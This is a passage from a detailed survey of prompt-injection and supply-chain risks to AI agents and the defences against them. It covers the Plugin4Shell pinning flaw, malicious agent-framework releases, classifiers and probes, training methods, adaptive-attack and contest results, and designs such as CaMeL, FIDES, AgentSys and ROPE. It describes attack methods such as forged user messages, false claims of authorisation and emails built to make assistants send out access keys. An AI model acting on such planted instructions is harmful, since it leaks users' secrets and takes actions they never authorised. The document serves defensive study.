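A larger gap in the method is that the server's operator can change the program behind a tool without changing the tool's description. An email tool could start sending a copy of each message to a stranger, and every hash would still match. If the company runs the server on its own machines, it can pin that program like any other software. If someone else runs the server, the company has to rely on the operator's assurance that the program hasn't changed.

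### Plugin4Shell

A correct pin provides no protection if the agent does not verify what it installs. On 17 September 2026, AIR published a flaw of this kind, called Plugin4Shell, that affected four coding agents: Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, GitHub Copilot and Google's Gemini CLI.

A plugin marketplace lists the location of each plugin's repository and can pin the plugin to the commit that reviewers approved by adding that commit's hash. All four agents asked Git for the pinned commit but did not check which commit they received. The request is ambiguous because Git also looks up names, some of which the repository's owner can choose. By choosing a misleading name, the owner could make the agent install different code while still reporting that it had installed the pinned version.

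The attacker needed control of the plugin's repository. A dishonest author, a thief with the author's password and a new owner all have that control, and a pin should protect against them. Digital Matters' *Plugin4Shell* (2026) notes that GitHub's documentation for the Copilot command-line program described pinned plugins as safe from later changes in the repository.

A marketplace could not supply the missing check because it provides only an address and a hash, and the agent fetches the code and interprets the hash on the user's machine. A reviewer who inspected the pinned commit would have found the genuine version. AIR says a marketplace could block one form of the attack by listing only plugins hosted on GitHub, but this would exclude other hosts that the agents officially support and would not help users of Gemini CLI.

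To fix this, the agent can check which commit is in the folder after fetching the plugin, and stop if it differs from the pinned one. Constantin (2026), in *Plugin4Shell*, describes this as a one-line fix. AIR informed all four vendors in June, and Digital Matters compared AIR's account with the vendors' pages on 27 September.

| Agent | Status on 27 September 2026 | What the vendor has made public |
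|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Fixed in version 2.1.179, released in June | The release notes do not mention the fix |
| Codex | Fixed in version 0.146.0 | The list of changes includes the new check |
| GitHub Copilot | No fix reported | No entry about checking the installed commit |
| Gemini CLI | No fix planned | Google moved consumer users to another product in June |

The entry in OpenAI's changelog supports AIR's account of the flaw, so the finding does not rest only on the word of AIR, which has something to sell. The vendors have otherwise said little. Digital Matters found no security advisory from any of them and no CVE number, the public identifier used to track known flaws. A firm that decides when to update by reading release notes or lists of known flaws could easily have kept an old version of Claude Code.

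A company that uses an unpatched agent can copy each reviewed plugin into its own repository. The agent then installs from a repository that the plugin's original author doesn't control, but anyone who can change the company's copy can still change what the agent installs.

### What pinning and waiting would have done in November 2026

The same questions arise for the software developers use to build agents, such as the open-source Microsoft Agent Framework. On 17 November 2026, someone published two malicious versions of its agent-framework package on PyPI. According to *Microsoft agent-framework Compromised* (Read, 2026), from the security company Wiz, version 1.26.1 appeared at 20:35 UTC and version 1.26.2 at 21:08, and both were gone by about 21:30. They contained a program that stole passwords and access keys, mainly for Microsoft's Azure cloud service. It ran every time Python started,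 even if no application used the package.

Aikido's *Two malicious agent-framework releases hit PyPI in 33 minutes* explains that a project that accepted version 1.26 "or later" and was freshly installed that evening would have received the malware, while one pinned to exactly 1.26.0, the last safe version, would not. Automated build systems were especially exposed because many reinstall everything for each job and hold valuable credentials during the installation.

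The number of victims was probably small. The package averages about 41,000 downloads a week, or roughly 180 in 45 minutes, and only some of those would have been of the newest version. Wiz found that the attacker's inbox had received at most 50 transmissions. One infected machine could have sent several of them, but even a single transmission could contain working credentials for a company's cloud systems.

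In March 2026, attackers published malicious versions of a more popular package, LiteLLM, which connects programs to language models. People downloaded these versions more than 119,000 times in just over two and a half hours. PyPI puts LiteLLM's usual rate at about 1,700 installations a minute, or some 258,000 in that time. PyPI concludes that 40–50% of installations were unpinned and took the newest version. Pinning protected the others because they had requested an older version.

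Pinning would not have helped a developer who updated the pin to 1.26.1 that evening, perhaps because a tool suggested it. A waiting period covers this case by making the installer ignore any version younger than a set age. PyPI gives three days as an example. PyPI took 2 hours 32 minutes to quarantine the malicious LiteLLM releases and 3 hours 42 minutes to quarantine those of another package, telnyx. Even a one-day wait would have blocked all of these and both agent-framework releases.

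A waiting period only helps if someone finds the problem before it ends. Zenity's researchers found the malicious skills at least three weeks after they began trending, so a three-day wait would have done little for people who installed them in late July. Waiting could also become less effective if everyone did it, because some attacks are discovered through their victims. PyPI received 13 reports about LiteLLM from concerned users. But PyPI also works with researchers who scan new packages, and in the telnyx case reports from trusted volunteers triggered an automatic quarantine, so discovery does not depend entirely on early victims.

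When a new version fixes a security flaw, delaying the update leaves the flaw in place for longer. Two common update tools, Dependabot and Renovate, skip the waiting period for security updates by default. PyPI advises combining a delay with regular scans for known flaws so that urgent fixes can be installed without the delay.

Neither a pin nor a delay would have stopped the attacker from publishing. KBY Technologies' *Microsoft agent-framework PyPI Package Hijacked* stresses that the second malicious version appeared after someone had restored the clean one, so removing the first had not removed the attacker's access. Five days later, Microsoft had not explained how the attacker got that access. Owners also have to replace any credentials that the program has already stolen, because returning to 1.26.0 does not secure them.

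Provenance records might have given an early warning. Read found no release numbered 1.26.1 in Microsoft's source repository and no malicious code in its main branch. Version 1.26.1 also consisted of one file, while normal releases had two. This suggests that the attacker built the package elsewhere and uploaded it directly. If the project had consistently published provenance records and installers had required them, the installers could have rejected a package without one.

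The attackers who compromised another Microsoft package, durabletask, in May also uploaded directly to PyPI, though Wiz has not linked the two incidents. StepSecurity argues that Trusted Publishing would have prevented the durabletask upload. With Trusted Publishing, a project's build service obtains a short-lived credential for each release, so developers do not have to store a permanent one that a thief could use months later. But a thief can also steal a short-lived credential while the build is running, as the TanStack attack showed.

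### Harmful instructions with valid signatures

All of these checks compare what runs with the approved version, so they don't catch a mistaken approval. VirusTotal found a skill that told agents to report malaria in Nigeria as zero. That skill could have a valid signature, a complete lockfile and an accurate provenance record, and every agent that followed it would still give the false figure.

Pinning can even prolong the damage. When a marketplace discovers a malicious skill and publishes a corrected version, users who pinned the bad version keep it. A company that pins its add-ons therefore has to watch for withdrawn versions and be able to disable them quickly on its programmers' machines.

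Most of what an agent reads has no approved version. Each support ticket is new, so the assistant has to read text that nobody at the company has seen. A signature could prove which customer sent the ticket, but an instruction in it to send away the access key would be just as harmful.

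## Filtering content and training the model to resist

The software company can't approve support tickets before they arrive, so it needs protection that works on text nobody has read. A program can clean, mark or block suspicious text before it enters the context window. The company can also choose a model whose developer trained it to disregard planted instructions. Any of these measures can let an attack through or cause the assistant to lose or ignore text it needs.

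### Removing hidden text

Some attackers hide instructions from human readers, for example with white text on a white background or invisible Unicode characters. A filter can pass on only the text a person would see on a page or in an email. This takes little computation and works however the attacker words the instruction. But the instruction still reaches the model if the filter misses a hiding place, and a filter that removes too much also removes useful text, such as the image descriptions that websites provide for blind visitors.

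A filter that strips a page's HTML but keeps its hidden text can make an injection more likely to succeed, because the models that Khodayari and colleagues tested followed planted instructions more often in plain text than in HTML.

Attackers don't have to hide their instructions, though. A programmer who asks the assistant to look into a ticket may never read it, and Microsoft points out that even a plain text file can contain an injection.

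### Marking untrusted text

Spotlighting keeps the untrusted text but changes its appearance so the model can tell it apart from the user's request. A program transforms the ticket before it enters the context window, and the developer uses the system prompt (the model's standing instructions) to tell the model not to obey anything in text altered this way.

Microsoft describes three versions. Delimiting puts a marker before and after the ticket. The marker is partly random, so an attacker cannot easily guess it and fake the end of the passage. Datamarking inserts a special character between all the words, so even text in the middle of a long document is marked. Encoding converts the whole ticket into a scheme such as base64, which a capable model can decode but looks nothing like an ordinary request.

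The versions differ in how well they work, how easy they are to build and how much they disturb the task. Delimiting disturbs it least. Datamarking would be awkward for a coding assistant, which often has to copy text exactly. With encoding, a model that makes decoding mistakes will misread harmless tickets as well as hostile ones. In all three versions, the model still reads the planted instruction and may follow it.

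### Classifiers that look for injections

A classifier scores how likely a passage is to contain an injection. Microsoft trained its classifier, Prompt Shields, on known injection techniques in several languages and updates it as new techniques appear. The application must then handle any flagged passage, and blocking it may leave a customer's ticket unanswered or stop the agent halfway through a job.

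Such false alarms could far outnumber real attacks. If one web page in 120,000 contains an injection, as in the search by Khodayari and colleagues, a classifier that wrongly flags 1% of harmless pages would raise about 1,200 false alarms for every injected page. Injections may be more common in a company's support tickets than on web pages, but most tickets will still be harmless.

Classifiers also struggle with attacks that contain no suspicious wording. In *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) built 4,200 pairs of business emails that differed in a single clause. In one version the clause claimed that someone had already authorised the reader's assistant to act, for instance under a company policy, and in the other it made an ordinary request. They measured how often two classifiers from Meta, Prompt Guard and Prompt Guard 2, scored a random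 email of the first kind above a random email of the second. The classifiers did so 43% and 59% of the time, respectively, compared with 50% for guessing.

This was a harsh test because neither version contained the kind of phrase that Meta had trained the classifiers to find. The classifiers also saw only the email and not the user's request, but the same is true of any filter that reads only incoming text.

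The same limitation is why OpenAI compares spotting a well-made injection to spotting a lie. The email about a company restructuring claims that the reader's assistant is authorised to submit the employee's details. If that were true, the email would be routine office correspondence. It is an attack because the claim is false, and its wording does not reveal this. To detect the attack, a filter between the agent and the outside world would need information about the company that it usually lacks. OpenAI says that such filters usually miss fully developed attacks.

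The comparison with lying applies better to a filter than to the agent. If the programmer asked only for a summary of the ticket, the assistant does not need to check whether the ticket's claims are true, because summarising a ticket does not require sending an access key anywhere.

### Cleaning text and reading the model's internal state

*AgentSentry* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether outside text is steering an agent. After a tool returns a result, the program replays the agent's next step with a cleaned copy of that result, without carrying out any actions. If the agent still chooses the same action, the user's request probably supports it; otherwise, the outside text probably caused it. The program then removes the instructions from the result, keeps the facts, and lets the agent continue.

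In tests with three commercial models on AgentDojo, a widely used benchmark of simulated agent tasks, AgentSentry stopped every attack. The agents completed 76.1% of their tasks while under attack. With the best competing defence, between 1.54% and 7.26% of attacks succeeded, depending on the model, and the agents completed somewhat fewer tasks. AgentSentry raised a false alarm in 2% to 5% of harmless cases. The replays also take time and require extra calls to the model.

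A different method detects injections from the model's internal state. Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*, trained probes on eight models with public weights to detect whether the latest tool result contained an injection. Each probe is a simple classifier that computes a weighted sum of the model's internal activations just before the model starts its reply. On attacks, tasks and system prompts absent from their training data, the probes scored between 0.934 and 0.979, where guessing would score 0.5.

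The models often obeyed the injections anyway. Dong and colleagues call this a "knowledge–action gap", meaning that information about the attack is present in the model but does not reliably affect what it does. To address this, they begin the model's reasoning with a short warning whenever the probe detects an injection. On difficult AgentDojo tasks, this reduced the attack success rate from 34.6% to zero for Qwen3.5-27B and from 47.2% to 2.9% for the smaller Qwen3-8B.

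The probes still worked when a language model rewrote the attacks until they fooled the agent. But the rewriting did not select for attacks that evaded the probes, so an attacker who targeted the probes might do better. About a quarter of the test cases for one of the models contained an injection. The share would be far smaller in ordinary use, so false alarms would make up a larger share of all alarms.

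### Training on roles, channels and attacks

Developers teach a model an instruction hierarchy, which is an order of priority among the roles that label its messages. They write training conversations in which a lower-ranking text, such as a tool result, contradicts the user or the system prompt, and train the model to follow the higher-ranking text. They also need to include examples in which the lower-ranking text makes a compatible request that the model should follow. A model that learns the hierarchy too weakly will obey the instructions injected into the ticket, while one that learns it too strictly may refuse to follow the installation steps in a file, even though the programmer asked it to.

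StruQ uses two channels, one for trusted instructions and one for data, instead of several ranks of roles. The program that builds the prompt separates the channels with reserved markers and deletes any copies of those markers from the data, so an attacker cannot fake the boundary. Developers then train the model on examples where the data contains planted instructions and the correct answer ignores them. The program follows a fixed rule, but the model only learns to respect the boundary, so it can still follow instructions in the data by mistake.

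SecAlign, a related method, trains a model on pairs of answers to the same poisoned input. One answer does what the user asked and the other follows the planted instruction, and training makes the first more likely. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian used their paired emails to compare a SecAlign-trained version of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B with the ordinary model. When the user had asked only for a summary, neither model should have sent a reply. The ordinary model sent one in about half of the cases, while the SecAlign model sent one in 85% of cases with an ordinary request and 88% of cases with a claim of authority.

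In another test, they told both models to summarise emails and raise an alert about anything suspicious. The emails contained 4,300 injections written by people for an earlier public contest. Neither model carried out any of the injections, but the ordinary model reported 89.8% of them and the SecAlign model only 54.6%. The training may have taught the model to ignore planted text without reporting it. That protects the user from the immediate attack, but the company's security staff do not learn about it. These results concern one trained model, and the system prompt allowed some replies without the user's explicit permission, so they do not show that all such training has these drawbacks.

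Developers also train models to continue with the user's task when they encounter an injection. The training examples are injections that have worked, collected from hired testers, automated attackers and public contests. The main danger is that the model learns to recognise these attacks but remains vulnerable to new ones. Tests that use only old attacks will not reveal this weakness.

### Attacks tuned to the defence

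*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr et al., 2025) tested published defences with attacks tuned to each one. Most failed, including some whose developers had reported attack success rates near zero. The earlier tests had used a fixed set of attacks written without knowledge of the defence, but a real attacker can revise an attack after seeing the result.

Later tests have confirmed that injections succeed far more often when the attacker can revise them. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian used a language model to write emails that would trick an email assistant running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 into sending a message when the user had authorised only reading. The attacking model had the assistant's system prompt and could revise each email up to 15 times, in three separate runs per scenario. It succeeded in 96.7% of 150 scenarios, while the unrevised emails from the paired set succeeded in 0.67%. The most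 common trick was to forge an earlier message from the user. Without further changes, the best emails also succeeded in 63.3% of cases on GPT-5.4 and 92.6% on Gemini 3 Pro.

### The public competition

Human attackers tested a wider range of models in a three-week public contest on the platform of the security company Gray Swan. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. The scenarios covered coding, using tools such as email, and operating a computer through its screen. An attack succeeded if it made the agent take a specified harmful action and, in most scenarios, also kept any sign of it out of the agent's final reply.

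Attacks succeeded against every model, with success rates per attempt ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even against Opus 4.5, at least one attack succeeded in 13 of 37 scenarios. Successful attacks accumulated at a fairly steady rate throughout the contest, so the attackers did not run out of working ideas.

A real attacker's success rate could be higher or lower than these. The contestants saw the whole conversation and knew exactly which tool call they had to cause, while a stranger writing a support ticket would have neither advantage. But attacks also had to stay hidden to count, which excluded many that caused the harmful action. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and only about half of those also met the conditions on the final reply.

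General ability explained little of the difference in attack success rates between models. Those rates correlated only weakly with scores on a difficult science test, and the correlation could easily be due to chance. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 had nearly the same science score, but attacks on Gemini succeeded almost twice as often. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that the developer's training methods matter more than general ability.

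They also reran each of 2,679 successful attacks on every model. The 44 that had worked on Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models, while none of those taken from Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Opus 4.5. An attacker who finds a way past the best model can therefore probably use it against many others. One family of nearly identical texts worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models.

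According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Gray Swan has held the contest several more times, most recently in August 2026. It has also started a three-week programme that pays people for successful injections against agents in commercial use.

### Results for current models

The most detailed figures for a recent model come from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published on 1 September. Anthropic released a successor in November (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). The card covers a benchmark that Gray Swan built from contest attacks, as well as tests with Shade, Gray Swan's automated attacker. Most of the tests were run both with and without Anthropic's injection probes, which inspect tool results before the model acts on them.

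| Test of Fable 5.1 | Attempts per scenario | Success without injection probes | Success with added protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan benchmark, 37 scenarios | 1 | 0.1% | Not reported |
| Gray Swan benchmark, 37 scenarios | 15 | 1.0% | Not reported |
| Coding, older Shade attacker, 40 scenarios | 200 | 9.26% of attempts, 31 scenarios | 2.05% of attempts, 18 scenarios |
| Coding, stronger Shade attacker, 40 scenarios | 200 | 56.87% of attempts, 38 scenarios | 12.80% of attempts, 36 scenarios |
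| Computer use, 14 scenarios | 200 | 0.07% of attempts, 2 scenarios | 0.07% of attempts, 2 scenarios |
| Browser use, 110 scenarios | 10 | 2.64% of attempts, 10 scenarios | 0% of attempts, no scenarios |

The added protection in the browser test included a second classifier that judges the agent's actions, so the result of zero cannot be attributed to the probes alone.

The same model thus has an attack success rate of 0.1% in one test and 56.87% in another. The benchmark uses a fixed set of attacks, while Gray Swan trained the stronger Shade attacker on the same scenarios used in its test. Anthropic considers these conditions more favourable to the attacker than realistic ones, because real attackers know less about their target and risk detection with each attempt. However, the test was lenient in one respect, because Gray Swan trained the attacker against earlier Claude models and did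 not adjust it for Fable 5.1.

Probes reduced the stronger attacker's success rate per attempt by more than three quarters, but with 200 attempts it still succeeded in 36 of the 40 scenarios. The lower rate per attempt is somewhat reassuring for a company that expects an occasional opportunistic injection, but the result over 200 attempts matters more if someone can send the company hundreds of tickets.

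Many of the failures in the coding tests came from an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, which takes over from Fable 5.1 when a classifier suspects that a request could help with hacking. In the test with the stronger attacker, the classifier passed on about 64% of requests, and every successful attack went through Opus 4.8. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack. This may be because Fable 5.1 is very resistant, or because the classifier passed on the most dangerous attacks. Either way, a safeguard against hacking exposed users to prompt injection. Anthropic says it is working on the problem.

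### Figures that cannot be compared

On the Gray Swan benchmark, the best model from a developer other than Anthropic was Gemini 3.7 Flash, with an attack success rate of 9.2% after 15 attempts. Most others were between 24% and 53%. Gray Swan ran the tests, but Anthropic published the comparison. Gray Swan tested the other companies' models through their public services, which may include extra protection. It also gives participating developers the contest attacks on their own models, so developers may have trained later models on attacks similar to those in the benchmark.

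The benchmark changes too. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported a rate of 2.0% after 15 attempts for Claude Opus 5 when it came out. The card for Fable 5.1 gives 4.8% for the same model and number of attempts. In between, Anthropic added nine scenarios and 670 attacks to its report and started testing with its misuse classifiers switched on.

The difference between the benchmark's 0.1% for Fable 5.1 and the contest's 0.5% for Opus 4.5 also doesn't measure progress, because the contest figure includes every failed attempt, while the benchmark contains only attacks that had already worked on some model. When Dziemian and colleagues reran their selection of successful attacks, the rate for Opus 4.5 was 2.5%, five times its contest figure.

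OpenAI's results are harder to compare with these. VentureBeat, another technology news site, reported that the system card for GPT-5.2 included scores on injection tests but did not separate them by setting or show how they changed with repeated attempts. In the rerun of the contest attacks, which provides one fair comparison for Google, 45% of the attacks worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on the newer Gemini 3 Pro.

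### Whether models can become immune

Models have become more resistant, but Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian argue that agents may always remain open to some attacks. They start from contextual integrity, a theory of privacy by the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum. It holds that whether sharing information is appropriate depends on the sender, the recipient, the person it concerns, the type of information and the conditions under which it may be shared. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian apply the same test to an agent's actions. An attacker succeeds by convincing the agent of a false claim about one of these factors that would make the action appropriate if it were true.

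Their example is an email that requests a travel refund and says that the department head has approved it. If the agent cannot check this, it has the same information whether the approval is real or invented, so it must pay with the same probability, *p*, in both cases. It pays the fraudster with probability *p* and refuses the honest employee with probability 1 − *p*. These error rates add up to 1, so reducing one increases the other. A more intelligent agent would do no better, because nothing it can see shows whether the approval is real.

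The proof explicitly assumes that a true case and a false case look identical to the agent, and it does not establish that such pairs exist in every deployment. An agent that can ask the department head, look up the approval in the company's records or verify a digital signature can often tell them apart. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian reply that each check covers only some claims, while attackers can keep inventing new ones.

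Improvement in models does not refute this argument, because the tests mostly measure something else. In the contest scenarios, the harmful action was always clearly against the user's interests, such as marking an email about an urgent contract deadline as read. A perfect model could have refused every such action without refusing any legitimate request. Attack success rates in these scenarios could therefore fall to zero without solving the refund problem.

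Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's proof also does not cover many of the failures they measured. Their email assistant obeyed messages forged to look like the user's, but the harness can identify which messages the user really typed, and a model could learn to rely on that. Clearer instructions helped in another test, where a colleague's email combined a task the user had authorised with a message to an outsider that the user had not approved. GPT-5.4 sent the message in 34% of cases and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 6%. Once the user had stated that messages to outsiders needed approval, neither model sent any, although the older GPT-5.2 still did in 12% of cases, down from 65%.

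OpenAI's position is compatible with both sets of results. It expects a maximally intelligent model to resist deception better than a human worker would, but The Decoder reports that in December 2025 the company also said prompt injection might never be fully solved. Better training can stop the coding assistant from sending away an access key when the programmer asked for a summary, but an agent can't learn from training whether a department head approved a particular refund. Someone has to give the agent a way to check the approval, or limit how much it can pay out.

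## Keeping untrusted text from steering the agent's plan

If a model reads a support ticket before choosing its next step, a persuasive ticket can change that step, even if the model was trained to resist injections. Several designs try to choose the agent's steps from the user's request alone. Outside text can then supply values, such as a name or an address, but can't add steps. If a programmer asks for a summary of a ticket, the plan has no step for sending files, and the customer's text can't add one.

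This approach limits what an agent can do. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Willison, 2025) describes a paper by researchers from IBM, Google, Microsoft and elsewhere. The paper's designs deliberately keep agents from solving arbitrary tasks.

### One model plans and another reads

*The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) describes the simplest arrangement. A privileged model takes the user's request and can call tools, but it never receives untrusted text. A quarantined model reads the untrusted text and has no tools. An ordinary program, the controller, passes material between them.

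Suppose the user asks for a summary of the latest email. The privileged model requests the email, and the controller fetches it and stores it under a name such as $VAR1. The privileged model receives only that name and requests a summary of $VAR1. The controller passes the text to the quarantined model, stores the summary as $VAR2 and shows it to the user. An injection in the email can corrupt the summary, but it never reaches the model that can call tools.

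The controller may pass an answer back to the privileged model only if it can check that answer, for instance when the answer has to be one of a few fixed categories. Willison called his own solution "pretty bad". It is hard to build, and a single mistake that lets untrusted text through would undo the protection.

It also has a flaw that he did not notice at the time. Suppose a user asks the assistant to send Bob the document he requested at the last meeting, and says that Bob's address and the document's name are in the meeting notes. The privileged model can choose the right steps without reading the notes. But the quarantined model has to find the address, and anyone who can edit the notes can make it return a different one. The assistant would then follow the correct plan but send the document to the wrong address.

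### How CaMeL handles the request

Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues at Google DeepMind pointed out this flaw in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025) and built CaMeL to fix it. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains how it works. For Bob's document, the steps would be roughly these:

1. The planning model sees only the user's request and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. The program finds the notes, gets the document's name and Bob's address from them, fetches the document and sends it.
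2. A special interpreter runs the program. When a line needs information from the notes, the interpreter gives them to a reading model without tools, which has to answer in a set format, such as an email address.
3. The interpreter labels each value with its source and with the people who may read it. The address came from the notes, so its label records that, as does the label of anything the program computes from it.
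4. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels against a policy. The policy might permit an email only to a trusted recipient and otherwise require the user's approval.

If Bob's address is trusted under the policy, the document goes out without interruption. If an attacker has put another address in the notes, the plan stays the same, but the check stops the email or shows the user the unfamiliar address. Policies are short programs too, and *Architecting Secure AI Agents* (Xiang, Zagieboylo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of one that allows a calendar event only if all the attendees are trusted.

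CaMeL can also improve privacy. Reading is easier than planning, so a small model on the user's own machine could do the reading. The company that hosts the planning model would then never see the notes.

### CaMeL's results on AgentDojo

Researchers usually test such designs on AgentDojo, which has 97 user tasks in four simulated environments: an office workspace, travel booking, banking and Slack messaging. It combines these tasks with attackers' goals to make 629 attack cases, each with an injection in material the agent reads. Researchers report the share of tasks the agent completes and the attack success rate.

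The first version of the CaMeL paper's abstract reported that CaMeL solved 67% of the tasks. Later accounts give 77%, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. Other groups that ran CaMeL found it much less useful. *AGENTSYS* (Wen, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) reports that CaMeL completed 30.0% of tasks with GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, while an undefended agent completed 63.5%. No attack succeeded against CaMeL in that test.

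Some of that security comes from CaMeL stopping early, because an agent that does very little avoids many attacks. In a test with another model, MiniMax-M2.7, *MetaPermit* (2026) reports 5,581 attack cases in which CaMeL stayed secure but failed the user's task. In 4,706 of them, the agent made at most two tool calls and then ended with a message.

*The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) reports that CaMeL completed half as many of the banking tasks with its policy checks switched on. This matters when comparing published scores, because those measured without the checks are for a version of CaMeL that lacks part of its security.

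These tests may understate what CaMeL could do with a better model. The planning model has to write one complete, valid program, which is harder than choosing one tool call at a time. *MetaPermit* describes its results as out-of-the-box performance, and GPT-4o-mini is far weaker than current models.

CaMeL also uses more tokens, the pieces of text that providers usually charge for. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports that, with GPT-4o, the median AgentDojo task needed 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens as without a defence. Wen and colleagues counted 6.09 million tokens for CaMeL, more than seven times the undefended agent's 0.82 million. They used a different model and reported total tokens, which a few long tasks can raise considerably.

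Planning ahead is especially awkward for an agent that operates a computer through its screen, because the plan has to cover the many states the computer might be in. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), the planning model therefore produced about three times as much output as all the calls to the reading model combined. A run of 17 tasks, with five attempts at each, cost $5.40. Adding redundant checks raised this to $18.37.

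### FIDES plans one step at a time

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes Microsoft's FIDES, which keeps the ordinary agent loop, in which the model chooses a step after each result. FIDES attaches two labels to all data. An integrity label records whether an outsider could have written the data, and a confidentiality label records who may read it. Combined data carries the restrictions of all its sources. A summary of trusted and untrusted text is therefore untrusted, and if Ann, Bob and Carol may read one document and Bob, Carol and Dan may read another, only Bob and Carol may read a summary of both.

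The context window has labels too, so once the model has read an untrusted email, everything it does next counts as untrusted, and the policy blocks consequential actions such as a bank transfer. To keep those actions available, FIDES stores the email in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name, while trusted text stays visible. The model can send the hidden email to a separate model without tools for processing, or it can open the variable itself, in which case the restrictions apply.

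FIDES can also reveal a very small part of the hidden text. Suppose a user asks the agent to check three emails for a meeting request and create a calendar event if there is one. The next step depends on what the emails contain, so the separate model answers yes or no, and FIDES shows the planning model only that answer. An attacker may be able to make the answer wrong, but a yes or no cannot contain an instruction. Costa and colleagues left this feature out of their AgentDojo tests because most of the tasks did not need it.

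In those tests, with GPT-4o, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent and 21 against FIDES with its policies switched off. With the policies on, none succeeded, although AgentDojo's automatic scoring counted three that Costa and colleagues rejected after checking them by hand. The labels could not miss an attack because the team had marked as untrusted every field that any AgentDojo attack uses, whereas a company has no list of the places an attacker will use.

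FIDES completed an average of 50% of tasks across the four environments, while the ordinary agent without policies completed 84%. The paper's introduction reports that FIDES completes 8% more tasks than a basic agent, but that agent was subject to the same policies and completed 42%. A better model reduces the loss. In the travel environment, FIDES completed 41% of tasks with GPT-4o and 68% with o1, an OpenAI reasoning model.

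### Secrets that the labels miss

CaMeL's labels protect a secret only if they track everything that could reveal it, and Garby and colleagues found two places where they don't. First, CaMeL updates a variable's label when a line of the program changes the variable. If a secret determines whether that line runs, an unchanged variable also reveals something about the secret, but its label doesn't reflect this. Second, the program around the interpreter retries after a failure. Whether the policy blocked an attempt can reveal one bit of a secret, and repeated attempts can reveal the rest.

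An outsider would probably find these leaks hard to exploit, because the outsider's text does not reach the model that writes the program. Still, the leaks show that CaMeL's labels are not a proof of security. FIDES has a similar gap by design. Someone who can watch the order of its tool calls may learn a little about private data, and Costa and colleagues argue that preventing this would rule out too many useful actions.

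Garby and colleagues designed a small programming language for agents in which every value carries a label and every operation passes it on. They proved its security properties with Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs. The proof does not rule out leaking information through whether a program finishes. On AgentDojo's banking tasks, their agent completed about as many tasks as CaMeL running without its policy checks, and it resisted all but 2 of 1,296 attacks.

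### AgentSys keeps tool results out of the main context

In an ordinary agent, an injection stays in the context window and gets another chance to work at every later step. On AgentDojo tasks with four tool calls, Wen and colleagues found that injections succeeded 60.5% of the time when they arrived with the first tool result and 15.4% of the time when they arrived with the second.

The AgentSys design gives each tool result to a temporary worker, a separate run of the model. Before calling a tool, the main agent lists the fields it wants back, such as a name and an email address. The worker reads the full result and fills in the fields, and the main agent receives only those fields. The main agent can then choose its next step, so it does not have to plan the whole task in advance.

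A worker may need more tools to fill in the form. Another model must approve any call that would change something, such as sending a message or buying a product. This model is given the user's request and a record of the calls, but none of the tool results. If it rejects a call, AgentSys removes any text in the result that looks like an instruction and lets the worker try again, up to a fixed limit.

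With GPT-4o-mini, AgentSys reduced the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 30.7% to 0.8%. It completed 64.4% of tasks, compared with 63.5% for the undefended agent, a difference of less than one task in 97. It used about four times as many tokens as the undefended agent and about half as many as CaMeL. The separate workers accounted for most of the reduction in attacks. Without the approving model and the cleaning step, attacks still succeeded only 2.2% of the time, but the agent completed fewer tasks.

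AgentSys offers less certainty than a fixed plan because a field meant for a name can hold a whole sentence, which the main agent then reads. The main agent also accepts any valid JSON, a standard data format, so the worker can depart from the list of fields it is meant to follow. When an attacking model refined its injections against AgentSys, their success rate rose to 2.1% overall and 6.9% in banking.

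### ROPE checks where a value came from

*ROPE* (Ma, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) protects the values in a tool call that could do harm, such as the recipient of a payment. It does this without hiding anything from the agent or fixing its plan in advance. Before the agent starts, a language model reads the user's request and sets a rule for where each sensitive value must come from. The rule may require the value to appear in the request itself, in a message from a sender the user named, or in the user's own records, such as past orders.

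A program records the origin of everything the agent reads, using evidence that an attacker cannot fake in the text, such as an email's verified sender address. When the agent tries to change something or send data out, a fixed rule blocks the call unless every sensitive value appears in the permitted sources. Rewording an injection cannot change the result of this check.

The example of Bob's document shows how ROPE differs from CaMeL. If Bob is in the user's contacts, ROPE can set his address at the start, and an altered address in the notes will fail the check. If his address appears only in the notes, and outsiders could have edited them, ROPE refuses to use it even though the user mentioned the notes. CaMeL could instead ask the user about it.

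Ma and colleagues tested ROPE mainly on AgentDyn, a newer benchmark of 60 tasks in which agents often have to change their plans. Three of ROPE's five developers also helped create AgentDyn. With ROPE, at most 0.3% of attacks succeeded on each of four models, but the agents' task completion rates were 8 to 20 percentage points lower than without a defence. CaMeL completed no AgentDyn tasks with any of the models.

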